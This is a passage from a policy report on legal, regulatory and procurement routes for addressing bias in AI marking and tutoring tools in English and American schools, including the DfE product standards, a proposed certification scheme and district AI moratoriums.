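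A supplier that deals only with the school is again hard to hold liable. It is liable if it knowingly helps the school discriminate, but a company that never tested whether its marking tool treats groups differently can say that it didn't know. The Act also covers anyone who provides services to the public, so it applies directly to a company that offers the public a chatbot.

As public bodies, state schools and universities are also subject to the public sector equality duty, which requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty concerns how they make decisions, so a school can breach it even if the tool turns out to be fair.

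*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) shows how the duty applies to bought-in technology. The police had scanned crowds in Cardiff with facial recognition software made by NEC. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face was probably among those scanned, challenged them in court. NEC would not disclose what its training data contained, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court of Appeal accepted that NEC's reasons might be understandable, but ruled that they did not excuse the police from a duty that was theirs alone. The force had never tried to find out, either itself or through independent testing, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex.

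The police had also pointed out that an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software. The failure to check was itself the breach, and the court did not find that the software was biased.

The same section of the Equality Act binds a state school, so a court would probably reason the same way about a marking tool. A school that accepts a supplier's refusal to share bias results and does nothing else is open to legal challenge. It could instead run a small paired test or ask for an independent evaluation. What counts as due regard depends on the circumstances, so a court would expect more from a large academy trust that adopts a marking tool for final grades than from a village school trying out a quiz generator.

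### One student, two systems

Suppose the student whose geography essay got 11 instead of 14 wants to take action. She moved to the country at age eleven and attends a state-funded school, and her teacher accepted the tool's mark. The table lists her main options.

| Route | Against whom | What she must prove | What she could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Title VI lawsuit | School district | The school marked her down because of her national origin | A court order and damages, but not for distress |
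| US: complaint to the Office for Civil Rights | School district | Facts that suggest intentional discrimination or a failure to support English learners | A change in the school's practice |
| US: Equal Educational Opportunities Act lawsuit | School district | The school failed to take appropriate action on a language barrier that impeded her learning | A court order to improve support |
| US: state lawsuit, if she lives in Illinois | School district | The marking has a discriminatory effect by national origin | A court order, damages and legal fees |
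| England: indirect discrimination claim in the county court | Governing body or academy trust | The marking disadvantages people of her origin, and her too | A declaration, a court order and possibly damages |
| England: judicial review under the equality duty | Governing body or academy trust | The school did not properly consider bias when it adopted the tool | A ruling that the decision was unlawful, which may cancel it |

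A student who writes in a second language and believes a tool is biased against her first needs evidence. She can easily test the tool by submitting her own essay several times, both as written and with the grammar corrected. If the corrected copy gets 14 each time and the original gets 11, the tool is marking down her grammar. That supports her own case but is weak evidence about the group, so she also needs results for other second-language writers, which neither the school nor the supplier can easily produce alone.

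In the United States, the student's Title VI claim requires proof of intent, and this evidence shows only an effect. The tool responded to her wording and the teacher trusted it, so she would almost certainly lose. A federal complaint about the gap alone would now fail too. Her language-support claim does not require proof of intent, but a court is unlikely to find that one low mark impeded her learning. She would have a stronger case if the school used the marks to keep her out of an advanced class. In Illinois, the same evidence, with group figures, would support a real claim.

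In England she does not need to prove intent. Once she shows facts from which a court could find discrimination, the school has to disprove it or justify the practice. It would probably say that the tool saves teachers' time and marks consistently. Those are legitimate aims, but the school would struggle to explain why a teacher could not review the marks of students who are still learning English. She has six months to bring the claim. If the discrimination was unintentional, the court must consider other remedies before it awards damages, and damages for three marks on a school essay would be small. A corrected mark and an order to stop relying on the tool are more realistic remedies.

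A claim under the equality duty has a lower burden of proof but a shorter deadline, normally no more than three months. If the school never asked the supplier about second-language writers, a pupil has little evidence of indirect discrimination but a good argument that the school breached the duty. Judicial review is expensive, so a campaign group is more likely to bring such a case than a fourteen-year-old's family.

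### How enforceable these laws are

Discrimination law is clear about who has the legal duty. In both countries it is usually the school, which can stop using the marking tool or check its marks but cannot fix the tool itself.

Neither country's law sets a figure for an unacceptable gap between groups, so each case depends on evidence and argument. The British equality duty is the easiest to check, since an inspector can ask for the school's record of what it considered before adopting the tool. This check shows only whether the school looked for bias, so a school that looked carelessly might still pass.

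The United States and Britain differ most in who can check a tool for bias. The US Office for Civil Rights can demand a school's data but has given up its power to act on unequal results by race or national origin. Students in a few states can act on those results themselves. In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate and students can sue, but neither has routine access to the marks a supplier's tool gives.

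Under discrimination law, American schools can lose federal funds, and British courts can award damages or cancel a decision to adopt a tool. In practice, though, most students would win a new mark or a change of policy at one school, while the supplier kept selling the same tool to others. A school that has to pay for a claim can usually pass the cost to the supplier only if its contract allows it.

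## Official standards and certification schemes

Discrimination law holds schools responsible for tools that they can't fix. A ministry can shift some of that responsibility to suppliers without waiting for an AI law, because it already controls much of what schools must do. It can publish a standard for products, tell schools to consider it before they buy, and make it a condition of their funding.

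England's standard for AI products is only guidance, but rules that schools must follow give it some support. Schools must have regard to the statutory safeguarding guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, which has referred them to the ministry's AI standards since 2025. Academies, the state schools that charitable trusts run under agreements with the ministry, must also follow its Academy Trust Handbook. BESA, the trade body for educational suppliers, notes that the 2026 handbook requires trusts to bring all their contracts for management information systems into line with a ministry framework by September 2027. That one paragraph set terms for the suppliers of thousands of schools, and the ministry could use the same method for marking tools.

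### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education published its "product safety expectations" for generative AI in January 2025 and expanded them into standards a year later. The first version set outcomes and left suppliers to decide how to reach them. The second adds sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation, and parts of these are very specific.

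Technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, helped to shape the first version, according to the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*. The department's slides, *Generative AI in Education* (2026), report that it held discussions in schools with more than 1,000 pupils before writing the second. Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected by Data welcomed the second version in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026). He credits students with many of the changes and suspects that many tools already in schools fall short of the revised version.

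The standards now have thirteen headings:

| Heading | Tools it applies to | One thing the ministry expects |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | All | Evidence for every claim about the product |
| Educational use cases | All | A statement of which listed uses the product serves |
| Filtering | For learners | Blocking of harmful content throughout a conversation |
| Monitoring and reporting | For learners | A log of prompts and responses, and alerts to staff |
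| Security | All | Resistance to users who try to trick the tool out of its limits |
| Privacy and data protection | All | A data protection assessment, kept up over the tool's life |
| Intellectual property | All | No commercial use of pupils' or teachers' work without permission |
| Design and testing | All | Testing with a diverse and realistic range of users |
| Governance | All | A risk assessment and a complaints procedure |
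| Cognitive development | For learners | Reports on how often learners ask the tool to do their work |
| Emotional and social development | For learners | Time limits that learners cannot bypass |
| Mental health | For learners | Detection of distress, with a route to human help |
| Manipulation | All | No flattery, false confidence or steering towards paid options |

Eight of the thirteen standards apply to a marking tool that only teachers use. Teachmate treats the filtering standard as not applicable because its users are teachers, although it does filter content. This is a correct reading of the ministry's wording, and it means that fewer standards apply to software that proposes a pupil's mark than to a chatbot that quizzes the pupil.

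The Department for Education's standards have no separate heading for fairness. Under design and testing, the department lists the Equality Act 2010 and the data regulator's guidance on avoiding bias among the rules that the standards "could help" suppliers to follow. But a supplier can meet every standard without measuring whether its tool treats groups of pupils equally.

Some of the standards could cause unequal treatment. Under them, tools for learners should watch for signs of emotional dependence, such as repeated greetings and reluctance to end a session, and notify the school's safeguarding lead of worrying patterns. An autistic pupil may seem dependent because they greet the tool the same way every time and dislike stopping halfway through a task. A pupil with limited English may write "I hate this, no one help me" about a fractions question and be mistaken for a child in distress.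 The ministry sets no limit on false alarms for any group, though suppliers and schools could count them much as they count a detector's false accusations. Hard time limits raise a smaller problem for pupils who read or type slowly, and the ministry lets teachers override the limits if they record why.

### What the testing standard obliges a supplier to do

The call for "sufficient" testing is the closest thing in the standards to a fairness requirement. The supplier of the geography marker has to test it on the kind of work schools will give it, with more than one kind of user, and test each new version or model before release. Testing it only on essays written by the supplier's own staff would not be enough.

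Under the ministry's standard, suppliers should test their tools with a diverse and realistic range of users, but the users of a marking tool are teachers. A supplier could meet this requirement by watching male and female teachers from village schools and city academies upload essays and fixing whatever confused them, without comparing the marks of first- and second-language writers. Under a fairness requirement, suppliers would have to check the tool's results for the students whose work it marks. The ministry also leaves open whether schools may see the results of suppliers' testing.

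The ministry lists specific actions that suggest a pupil is letting the tool think for them, such as accepting an auto-complete suggestion of more than a few words. An equally precise fairness standard might require the supplier to compare false-fail rates for first- and second-language writers before release and after every change of model. The comparison would use at least 1,000 essays that two people have marked independently, and the supplier would give the results to any school that asks.

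Until the ministry adds something like this, a school can use other parts of the standards. Suppliers should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", so a company that advertises unbiased marking should be able to produce a comparison between groups. A product should also "consistently perform as intended", and a school could argue that a geography marking tool fails to do this if it takes off three marks for grammar. The ban on flattery, which also covers teachers' tools, might apply to some of what Tan and colleagues found, which was that models gave students described as Black more praise and fewer requests for evidence. An inspector would see that pattern only by sorting the feedback by group, which the standards do not require.

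### The certification proposal

UK ministers moved slowly towards certification. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* describes a debate on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill in which the government rejected amendments to set standards for classroom technology and offered only to "consider consulting" on a certificate for generative AI. By October 2026, ministers were planning a certification scheme for educational technology. Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, reported that the plan followed a government-funded pilot, which found that schools had persistent trouble working out which products would meet their needs. It was not yet clear what the standards would be, when the scheme would start or whether companies would have to take part.

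The consultation that opened on 10 November 2026 gave some detail on the scheme's scope. Besides AI tutors and management information systems, the scheme would cover filtering tools, according to Lucas, and platforms for pupils with special educational needs, according to Tes. It would apply only in England. Because its purpose is to help schools choose products, it would not cover a chatbot that a pupil uses at home on a personal account.

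The ministry, rather than private certification bodies, would run the scheme. Joining would be voluntary, though ministers have threatened to make it a legal requirement if uptake is low. Tes reports that companies "would have to" design products to reduce harm, but for now that is best read as a condition for getting the certificate.

Bias does not appear to be a central criterion for accreditation. According to Lucas, it would focus on whether products meet safety requirements, and Tes quotes the aim to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". A fourteen-year-old who gets 11 instead of 14 has been marked unfairly, but few people would call that a safety problem. If the ministry certified products against its 2026 standards alone, the geography marker could pass without anyone comparing its results between groups. The Department for Education still listed the consultation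 as open in early December, so anyone who wants such a comparison can ask for it.

Leaving bias out of a certification scheme could make matters slightly worse, because head teachers are likely to assume that a certified tool has been checked for it. A school might then not ask whether the tool treats second-language writers fairly. The Court of Appeal's reasoning in the *Bridges* case suggests that relying on the certificate would be a weak defence under the equality duty, since the assessors had never tested for bias. The certificate should at least list what the assessors did not examine.

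A week before the consultation, the education minister Paul Waugh said the government was also working on a code of practice for education technology (Tes, *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister*, 2026). This code too may have little to do with equal treatment, since one of the government's worries is "gamification", meaning game-like rewards that keep pupils on a screen for longer.

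### Should the ministry be the assessor?

Private certifiers are paid by the companies they assess, which can give them a reason to be lenient that a ministry assessing products itself does not have. Private AI assessment is also a young profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats the quality of assessors, their skills and their access to information about AI systems as problems that the market has yet to solve.

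The objection is that the ministry would write the standard, decide who met it and influence what schools bought. BESA already makes this complaint about the market for management information systems. It argues that a department that sets contract terms, makes the purchasing route compulsory and judges suppliers' performance is regulating the market, and it objects that suppliers have no published threshold and no route of appeal. BESA represents the companies under assessment, so it has an interest in softer treatment, but it is right about thresholds. Without one, a supplier whose marking tool was refused a certificate because of "concerns about bias" could not know what to fix, and parents could not know what a certified tool had passed. A published limit on how often a tool wrongly fails pupils' work would help both, and an appeal panel could check the ministry's calculations.

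### Paperwork and testing

The EDDS Institute's criticism of document-based checks applies to Teachmate's table, and also to certification if assessors only read what suppliers send them. The institute wants independent audits of how systems behave, checks that their safeguards work in practice, and standardised risk reports.

The case for reviewing suppliers' documents instead of testing their products is mainly that it takes less labour. The UK government's *Assessment of the education technology market in England* (2026) analysed data on more than 1,000 companies. If an assessor needed two weeks to test one product from each of 1,000 companies, the work would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 people for a year. Spending a day on each supplier's documents would take about five people. If a supplier lies in a document, a school can also use it as evidence when trying to leave the contract.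 But a bigger risk than lying is that a supplier honestly reports the results of a test that was not designed to find bias, and reading more documents will not expose that.

The ministry could afford a mixed scheme, accepting documents from suppliers of timetabling software and lesson planners, and testing the behaviour of tools whose mistakes affect individual pupils, mainly markers, detectors and tutors. The UK Safer Internet Centre already runs an accreditation scheme that assesses schools' web filters against set standards. Filters are easier to test than markers, detectors or tutors, because an assessor can request a forbidden page and see whether it loads. Even so, Powell writes in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that accreditation is "not a guarantee" and that schools still need to test what they use.

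The ministry could test every marking tool that applies for certification on a secret set of essays, commissioned for the purpose and each marked by two examiners. It would need separate sets for different subjects and ages, and would have to replace the essays regularly, since suppliers might otherwise tune their tools to them.

### Fees and small companies

A shared set of essays would also partly address the worry that certification shuts out small companies. A flat fee of £5,000 would be 0.1% of turnover for a company with sales of £5 million and 10% for one with £50,000. The cost of producing evidence could matter more than the fee. If 50 suppliers each had 1,000 essays double-marked separately, they would spend over 16,000 hours on much the same work. Small suppliers are also more likely to rent a model they cannot inspect, which makes it harder for them to answer questions about training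 data.

The simplest way to make certification affordable for small suppliers is to scale fees to turnover, and the ministry could pay for the first assessment. A lower standard for small companies would be a mistake, because a wrong mark does a pupil the same harm whoever sold the tool. Certification may also help small suppliers by giving schools that might otherwise prefer a famous name a reason to consider a company they don't know. That works only if schools notice certificates and assessments take weeks rather than a year, since a start-up can run out of money while it waits.

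### Joining by choice

A voluntary scheme attracts suppliers that expect to pass. If the geography marker's supplier suspects a gap between groups, it can choose not to apply, and a school that sees no certificate cannot tell whether the tool would have failed or the supplier just neglected to apply. The threat of making certification compulsory is meant to deal with this, but it depends on how the ministry measures uptake. If 70% of suppliers joined, the scheme might look successful while the most widely used marking tool stayed outside it. A better measure is the share of pupils whose schools use certified tools. The UK government's market study found no single database of the companies or of how schools use technology, so the ministry would first have to collect those figures.

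Making standards compulsory would also need legislation, which a government can be slow to pass. Parliament had an opportunity to set standards in the schools bill, and suppliers may reasonably doubt that another will come soon.

### Exam boards and universities

Exam regulation has firmer rules than product certification. In April 2024 Ofqual stated that an exam board may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, because its rules require human judgement in marking. It cited the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Boards may use AI to support marking, for example by checking the consistency of human examiners. Ofqual's general conditions also require boards to look for features of their qualifications that could disadvantage students who share a characteristic, and to remove any disadvantage they can't justify. Ofqual can fine a board up to 10% of its turnover.

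The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, applies the same principle to coursework that teachers mark. A teacher may use an AI tool to help mark an A-level geography investigation, but must read the whole piece and decide the mark. The rule protects students best when the teacher decides before seeing the tool's mark, because a teacher who sees that mark first is likely to choose one close to it.

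None of this covers ordinary classwork, such as a fourteen-year-old's geography essay. Ofqual regulates qualifications, and schools are free to mark classwork as they like. Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026) reports a more recent speech on pupils' use of AI, in which Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, called "outsourcing" students' thinking an assault on human potential.

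Universities in England are regulated by the Office for Students, whose registration conditions apply whatever technology a university uses. The conditions require assessment to be valid, meaning that it tests what it was designed to test, and reliable, which includes treating students on a course consistently. A marking tool that gave second-language writers three marks fewer for the same geography content would meet neither requirement. The regulator can fine a university up to £500,000 or 2% of its income, whichever is higher, and in the worst cases end its registration.

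One of the same conditions, however, requires universities to assess students' technical proficiency in English, to an extent that suits the level and content of the course. A university could therefore argue that its regulator required it to deduct the three lost marks. This defence should fail if the mark scheme gives no marks for grammar, since students are entitled to know what their work is marked on. If the scheme gives marks for grammar, it should state how many, so that an auditor can tell a deliberate deduction from one the tool made by itself.

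### Australia's framework and product checks

Australia's education ministers approved a national framework for generative AI in schools in October 2023. Unlike England's standards, the framework makes fairness one of its main principles, alongside teaching and learning, wellbeing, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security. Under fairness, schools should use tools that are accessible to pupils with disabilities, consider pupils in remote areas, and use AI in ways that reduce unfair discrimination. Schools should also respect the cultural rights of Indigenous peoples, which England's standards do not cover.

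The framework guides schools' use of AI but sets no test that products must pass. Safer Technologies 4 Schools assesses products separately. Education Services Australia, a company owned by the education ministers, runs the programme for school systems in Australia and New Zealand. Suppliers answer questions about their products and provide evidence, and the assessments focus on security and privacy. A tool could therefore do well in the assessment while a school using it fell short of the framework's fairness principle, and the school would have little way of knowing.

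The arrangement does have one advantage in a country where states run the schools. A supplier goes through a shared assessment instead of a separate one for each state, which cuts costs for small companies. Adding a paired test to that assessment would be easier than building a new scheme.

### Badges and pledges

Where governments have not acted, charities and companies have offered their own assurances. In 2022 Digital Promise, an American non-profit organisation, launched a certificate focused on racial equity with the Edtech Equity Project. According to THE Journal's *Digital Promise Launches New Prioritizing Racial Equity in AI Design Product Certification* (2022), the certificate requires suppliers to look for racial bias in their algorithms and design, reduce it, and be open about how they do so. The first company to earn it was SoapBox Labs, which makes speech recognition software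 for children.

Suppliers earn this certificate by following a process and disclosing it. A supplier can describe a careful search for bias and still sell a tool with a gap of any size, because the certificate sets no maximum. It addresses race, so it would only partly cover second-language writers. Digital Promise's *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* (2025) introduced a broader certificate, Responsibly Designed AI, which 39 district leaders, school staff and researchers helped to design. The organisation presents it as an independent alternative to suppliers' marketing promises, and it is stronger than those. However, applying is voluntary, and a company that lost the badge could still sell its product.

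A company's pledge is weaker still, since the company both writes it and judges whether it has kept it. Its legal value depends on the wording. A court could not measure whether a supplier had kept a promise such as "We are committed to fair AI". But "We test every release for differences between first- and second-language writers and publish the results" is a statement of fact, and a school that signed a contract because of it may have a claim if it was false. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deceptive marketing.

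The Student Privacy Pledge, which hundreds of American education technology companies signed after its launch in 2014, shows the limits of relying on a regulator to enforce voluntary promises. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Google had broken the pledge by collecting data on students' browsing. Google denied it, and the commission announced no action. The pledge's organisers retired it in 2025. A school should ask for any promise that matters to it to be written into the contract, so that it can enforce the promise without a regulator.

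### Who could act on a three-mark gap

Measured against the four-part test of enforceability, the schemes differ most in how checkable their requirements are and in who can check them.

| Scheme | Duty-holder | Requirement on fairness | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's AI standards | Supplier | "Sufficient" testing, undefined | None outside the supplier | A school may buy something else |
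| England's proposed certificate | Supplier that applies | Safety is the focus | Ministry | No certificate, and perhaps a legal duty later |
| Ofqual's conditions | Exam board | A human role in marking, and removal of unjustified disadvantage | Ofqual | Fine of up to 10% of turnover |
| Office for Students' conditions | University | Valid and consistent assessment | Office for Students | Fine or loss of registration |
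| Australia's framework | Schools and school systems | Principle against unfair discrimination | Each school system | No national penalty |
| Company pledge | Company that makes it | Whatever the company promised | Usually nobody with access | Possible action for deception |

Ofqual comes closest to passing, because it can demand an exam board's marking data and punish a breach. It has no power over the companies that supply tools for classrooms, where most AI marking is likely to happen. The proposed certificate could cover those tools if the ministry made a few changes during its consultation. The ministry would have to add a limit on the gap between groups, run its own essays through each marking tool, and publish which version passed. It would also have to withdraw the certificate when a later version failed, but this would have little effect on a supplier unless schools had agreed to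 stop using tools that lose it.

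## Purchasing rules, approved lists and bans

A school can refuse a tool without waiting for a law or a national certificate. It decides what it pays for, what its devices can open and what its staff may use for marking, so a supplier that wants the sale has to take its requirements seriously. The school has the most power before it signs a contract. *How Districts Can Align AI with Students’ Civil Rights* (Burch, Byon and colleagues, 2026) points out that, after signing, a district is generally bound by the terms it accepted.

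Their survey of leaders in 27 large American urban districts suggests that buyers use this power mostly for privacy. Over 80% said that their AI contracts contain at least four privacy and data protections, but only about half have a protocol for assessing algorithmic bias or are developing one. Even that figure may flatter them, because when officials from one district gave conflicting answers, the researchers recorded the more generous one. (Google's foundation funded the study, and Google sells software to many of the districts.)

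### From inventory to withdrawal

A district that wants to control tools like the geography marker must first list what its schools use. *AIED and EdTech Procurement* (Hillman, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting of staff from UK schools, colleges and universities. One participant described a "Wild West" of tools that teachers sign up for without oversight. Another found that ten schools in the same trust were unknowingly buying similar products, and the trust built a shared dashboard of what each school uses. Free tools don't appear on invoices, so the district also needs records of which services staff and students sign in to.

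The district should then classify each use of a tool by risk, since one tool can have several uses. The Federation of American Scientists would classify a tool as high-risk if it affects discipline, placement, grading or graduation, or if it monitors behaviour. Most feedback tools would fall outside the high-risk class, as they do under the EU AI Act, so a district could add a medium-risk class for feedback and tutoring, in which a supplier has to pass a paired test but can skip most of the paperwork. Burch and colleagues advise starting with a few high-stakes tools and making one named official answerable for each. A committee may advise that official but should not make the decision.

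Next the district asks for evidence. The Federation's checklist covers who tested the tool, whether the tester had a financial interest in the sale, the error rates, and the results for each group of students. Under the checklist, vague assurances such as "tested for bias" are not enough. *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools*, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's guide for districts, also includes a check for whether a tool affects groups differently. A tool may be fair even if its supplier has no results by group, but the district must then run the test itself or limit the tool to practice work.

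If the evidence is good enough, the district negotiates the contract and approves the tool for a named use, version and period. The Federation wants each approval to lapse after three years unless the evidence supports renewing it, so that nobody has to prove harm to end it. In the meantime, a yearly review can count how often teachers change the tool's marks. If they raise second-language writers' marks far more often than other students', the tool is probably marking those writers too low. If they hardly ever change a mark, they may not be reading the essays.

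Withdrawing a tool also takes planning. A school that loses its marking tool in March needs teachers with time to mark by hand, and someone has to find and correct the marks the tool got wrong.

### Clauses that make fairness enforceable

An ordinary software contract covers price, security and service. Adding five clauses would let a district act on a three-mark gap. The wording below is for a marking tool, and its figures are examples.

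A district's contract can include a clause on results by group: "Each year, the supplier will report the tool's false-fail rates for first- and second-language writers, using at least 1,000 essays that two people have marked independently. No group's rate will exceed 8%, and no two groups' rates will differ by more than five percentage points." The district and the supplier then have an agreed limit before any dispute begins. Suppliers dislike the cost of the marking, and they worry that a bad result in a public body's files will reach journalists, competitors and lawyers. The district should supply the essays, with names removed but each writer's first language recorded. The same clause can cover other groups, such as disabled students.

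A contract clause on the right to test could read, "The district, or an evaluator it appoints, may run its own essays through the version of the tool that schools use, and may publish the results." Without this, the district depends on the supplier's choice of essays. Standard software terms often forbid automated testing or publishing comparisons. Suppliers say testers could expose their marking instructions to rivals and that every test costs them money, because they pay the model developer for each request. A confidentiality promise that covers the instructions but not the results would meet the first concern, and a yearly allowance of test essays would meet the second.

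A contract clause on changes could read, "The supplier will give 30 days' notice before it changes the model or the marking instructions, and will first send new results by group. No new AI feature will start until the district turns it on." Notice matters because test results apply only to the version tested. Burch and colleagues want districts to ban automatic activation because staff who know a product well tend to see a new AI feature as a routine update. Suppliers answer that developers retire models on their own timetable and that a security fix can't wait 30 days. The contract can allow urgent changes if the supplier reports them within two days and tests them within a month.

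A contract can set a deadline for repairs with a clause such as: "If a result breaks the limit, the district may switch off marking at once and stop paying for it. Within 30 days the supplier will correct the fault, show the correction on new essays, and list every piece of work that the faulty version marked." The student with 11 out of 20 would get her mark corrected through that list. Even a supplier that rents its model can correct a fault by rewriting the model's instructions, adjusting the marks or choosing another model, and the district doesn't need to know which it did. The right to switch off marking matters more than the deadline because it protects students the same day.

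A termination and refund clause could read, "If the supplier misses the deadline or refuses a test, the district may end the contract, recover its fees for the remaining term and take its data with it." Institutions at the UK meeting reported that contracts typically run for three to five years, a long time to keep a tool that fails. Suppliers resist such clauses because investors value predictable income. Burch and colleagues note that private equity firms own or back several of the largest American suppliers, and that this encourages bundled contracts that districts find hard to leave.

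A small district that asks a large company for all five clauses will often get the company's standard form in reply. Burch and colleagues would fail any supplier that refuses to provide the information needed for a bias check, but a district can do that only if it can manage without the product. If the district can win only one clause, the right to test the product and publish the results is probably the best choice, since other districts can then use those results.

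### AllHere

A refund clause does little to protect a buyer if the supplier runs out of money. In 2023 the Los Angeles school district agreed to pay AllHere, a start-up, up to $6 million for a chatbot called Ed to answer families' questions and suggest work to students. The district launched Ed on 20 March 2024, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). Three months later AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave. The district, which had paid about $3 million by then, took the chatbot offline.

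AllHere went bankrupt, and federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors, partly by falsely claiming contracts with school districts. A former AllHere engineer alleged that the company had unnecessarily included students' personal details in requests and shared those details with other companies, against the district's rules. Talk 1200's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026) reports that Superintendent Alberto Carvalho, who had championed Ed, resigned in June 2026 during an FBI investigation into the project. Carvalho denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged him.

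Nobody has shown that Ed treated groups of students differently, but the weaknesses in the purchasing process would also have hidden any such difference. The district could have called AllHere's supposed customers, read a sample of the chatbot's outgoing requests, and tied each payment to a working part of the product. Paying in arrears would also have limited the loss, because the district would have had less money to recover.

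### New York City's approval process and grading ban

New York City checks every tool through its Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA) process before schools may use it with students. Officials use ERMA to confirm that each supplier has met state requirements to sign an agreement on student data, explain what it collects and meet recognised security standards. New York City Public Schools states on its policy page that the process covers data privacy and security, and lists algorithmic bias among the areas it does not yet have the capacity to evaluate.

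The district's own account is a better authority than a headline on the *Student Impact* page of MarketScale, a trade news site, which credits the city with already requiring every AI tool to pass a bias and equity review before deployment. In September 2026 the city did promise an "exhaustive review" of all its classroom technology, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The announcement mentions ethics, transparency and evidence of learning, but not a comparison between groups of students.

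A rule on staff use of AI partly fills this gap. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work, but nobody may use it for grading, for monitoring behaviour, or for decisions on placement, promotion or graduation. A New York teacher who runs the geography essays through a marking tool breaks this rule, even though the moratorium doesn't apply. It is less clear whether a teacher may use AI to draft comments without a mark, and the differences Tan and colleagues found were in comments.

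### The moratorium and the pilots

For the 2026–27 school year, New York City has banned student use of generative AI tools from preschool to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 children. Chalkbeat reports that officials are disabling AI features in 38 products that the city buys, but have not published a list. One is Amira, a digital reading tutor that 222 schools use. Another is a reading curriculum from the publisher HMH, which says its elementary school programme contains no AI that students use. If a company can't turn off its AI features, the city will stop using the product. Officials have not explained how they will judge whether a company has removed enough AI.

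Students with disabilities keep any assistive technology listed in their IEP or 504 plan, the documents that record the support a school must give them. English learners keep the tools they need to take part in lessons. The city's examples include eye-tracking technology for students with cerebral palsy and an app that helps English learners talk to teachers. High school career courses and computer-based reading and maths tests are also exempt.

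High schools may apply to join one of five pilots, which the city limits to five classes per school and 50,000 students in all:

- Quill: reading closely and using evidence, for up to 15 minutes a week.
- Edia: step-by-step maths coaching, for up to 20 minutes a week.
- Brisk Teaching: guided practice on texts or videos that the teacher picks, once or twice a week.
- Playlab: apps built for particular assignments, including work on spotting bias in AI output.
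- Intel AI-Ready Schools: semester-long projects on community problems, for one period a week.

The pilots are the city's best chance to collect evidence on fairness, since thousands of students will use the same tools under similar conditions. But the city's listed selection criteria do not include equal treatment, and it is still writing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan". The pilots are also for general education classes, so they may provide little evidence about students in separate special education classes.

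### Los Angeles

Los Angeles has gone further on age, blocking generative AI for all of its students for the school year while it reviews teaching uses and safeguards. Until this autumn, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a course on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that a web filter called Lightspeed stops students' laptops from opening any site or app that it classes as an AI tool. The block applies on a personal device only if the student signs in with a district profile.

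The announcement surprised members of the school board, who had set up a committee to write an AI policy and learned of the block at the committee's first meeting. The committee meets until April 2027, when New York's advisory coalition is also due to report, so both districts will probably decide what to do next at about the same time.

### The case for a pause, and against it

Supporters of a pause argue that schools adopted these tools before anyone had tested them properly. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Georgetown University professor Meg Leta Jones says that a moratorium might lead to ideas for safe school products and that "we're just not even close". Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, argues that restrictions push companies to remove their worst features. There is some evidence for this. In August 2026 Google turned on its Gemini chatbot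 for many schoolchildren, and in November, after an outcry, it began requiring administrators to opt in.

A pause also stops harm that no one has measured yet, which matters when the approval process doesn't check for bias. But a pause alone produces no evidence. If New York and Los Angeles spend the year in meetings without running group comparisons, they will know no more about fairness in April than they did in September. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and had softened their position by the following August (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

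Critics also doubt that a ban can work. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the certifier Digital Promise, compared a ban to removing added sugar from food when he spoke to K-12 Dive. Victor Lee of Stanford told Klein that generative AI is now part of graphics programs, translation apps, software that reads text aloud and some predictive text. Los Angeles could not remove the AI summaries from Google's search results, so it told students not to interact with them.

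Crude filters could harm disabled students and English learners most, because a filter that blocks "AI tools" may also block a translator or a screen reader. New York's exemptions are sensible, but they work best for students who already have a formal plan. A dyslexic teenager without a diagnosis has to persuade the school that a reading tool is necessary. An exempt student may also be the only one in the room using a device, which shows classmates that they have a disability.

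Banning tools at school may also widen the gap between families, because students can still use AI at home, where better-off parents can pay for stronger products and neither district controls the accounts. On the other hand, a child can close a biased tutoring app at home but can't avoid one the school requires. The balance of harms probably depends on the tool. A pause is easiest to defend for tools used to evaluate students and hardest for tools that students need to read the page.

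### When the supplier sets the terms

In November Google showed how much a dominant supplier can limit a buyer's choice. According to Ortutay's *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026), administrators must now turn on Google's AI tools for students, or the students will lose Google Search. The block starts in January, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). Google argues that the change gives schools control over AI in their classrooms. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused the company of using its search monopoly "to coerce schools into adopting AI".

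Common Sense Media gave Google's AI search features its worst risk rating. It found that they completed all 180 homework assignments in its test and that neither schools nor parents could turn them off. A district could switch to another search engine, but many American schools rely on Google's software and laptops in the classroom. The Los Angeles school district was still reviewing its response in early November, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026).

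The clause on new features would not have prevented this, because Google is withdrawing an existing feature. A stronger contract would also bar the supplier from removing or degrading an existing service because the district declines an AI one. Few districts could win that term alone, but a state negotiating for all its schools might.

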